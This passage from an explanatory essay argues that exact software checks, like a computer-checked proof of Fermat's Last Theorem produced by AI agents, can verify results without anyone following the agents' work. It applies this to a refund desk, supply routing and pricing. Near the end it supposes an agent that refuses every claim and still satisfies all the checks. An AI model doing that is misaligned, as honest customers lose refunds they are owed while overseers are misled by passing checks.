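Mathematics provides a more serious objection to the idea that people need to understand how agents reach their results. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

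A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People have to trust the checker and confirm that the statement it verified is Fermat's Last Theorem, but they don't have to follow the proof, trust the agents or know how the agents found it. Thousands of steps can therefore be shown correct beyond reasonable doubt even if nobody has read them all.

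Companies can use the same approach wherever they can state exactly what counts as a correct result. Only some parts of a refund desk qualify.

| Requirement | Can software check it exactly? | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the recorded price | Yes | Whether the customer deserved a refund |
| The desk never pays the same claim number twice | Yes | Whether two claims describe the same damage |
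| Refunds never exceed $15,000 a day | Yes | Whether the agents refuse honest claims |
| The photograph shows the item the customer received | No | Someone may have to inspect the item |
| The desk treats customers fairly | No | People first have to agree on what is fair |

Supply routing is probably the easiest to specify of the tasks Cheek mentions. Software can confirm that a delivery plan visits every address, overloads no truck and keeps to the drivers' hours, but it can't prove that the roads will be open tomorrow. Pricing is harder, because a company sees what it earned at the price it chose but not what it would have earned at another.

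Exact checks help even when they cover only part of the work. A company that enforces the first three rules in the table no longer needs people to look for oversized, duplicate or runaway payments, so its staff can work on cases that require judgment. Knight Capital would have been far better off with a simple rule that stopped all orders once an account passed its limit.

However, an agent that refused every claim would satisfy all three rules, so somebody has to understand the desk well enough to notice what the rules leave out. A company also has to reconsider its requirements whenever its products, customers or the methods of fraud change, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem has meant the same thing since the 17th century.
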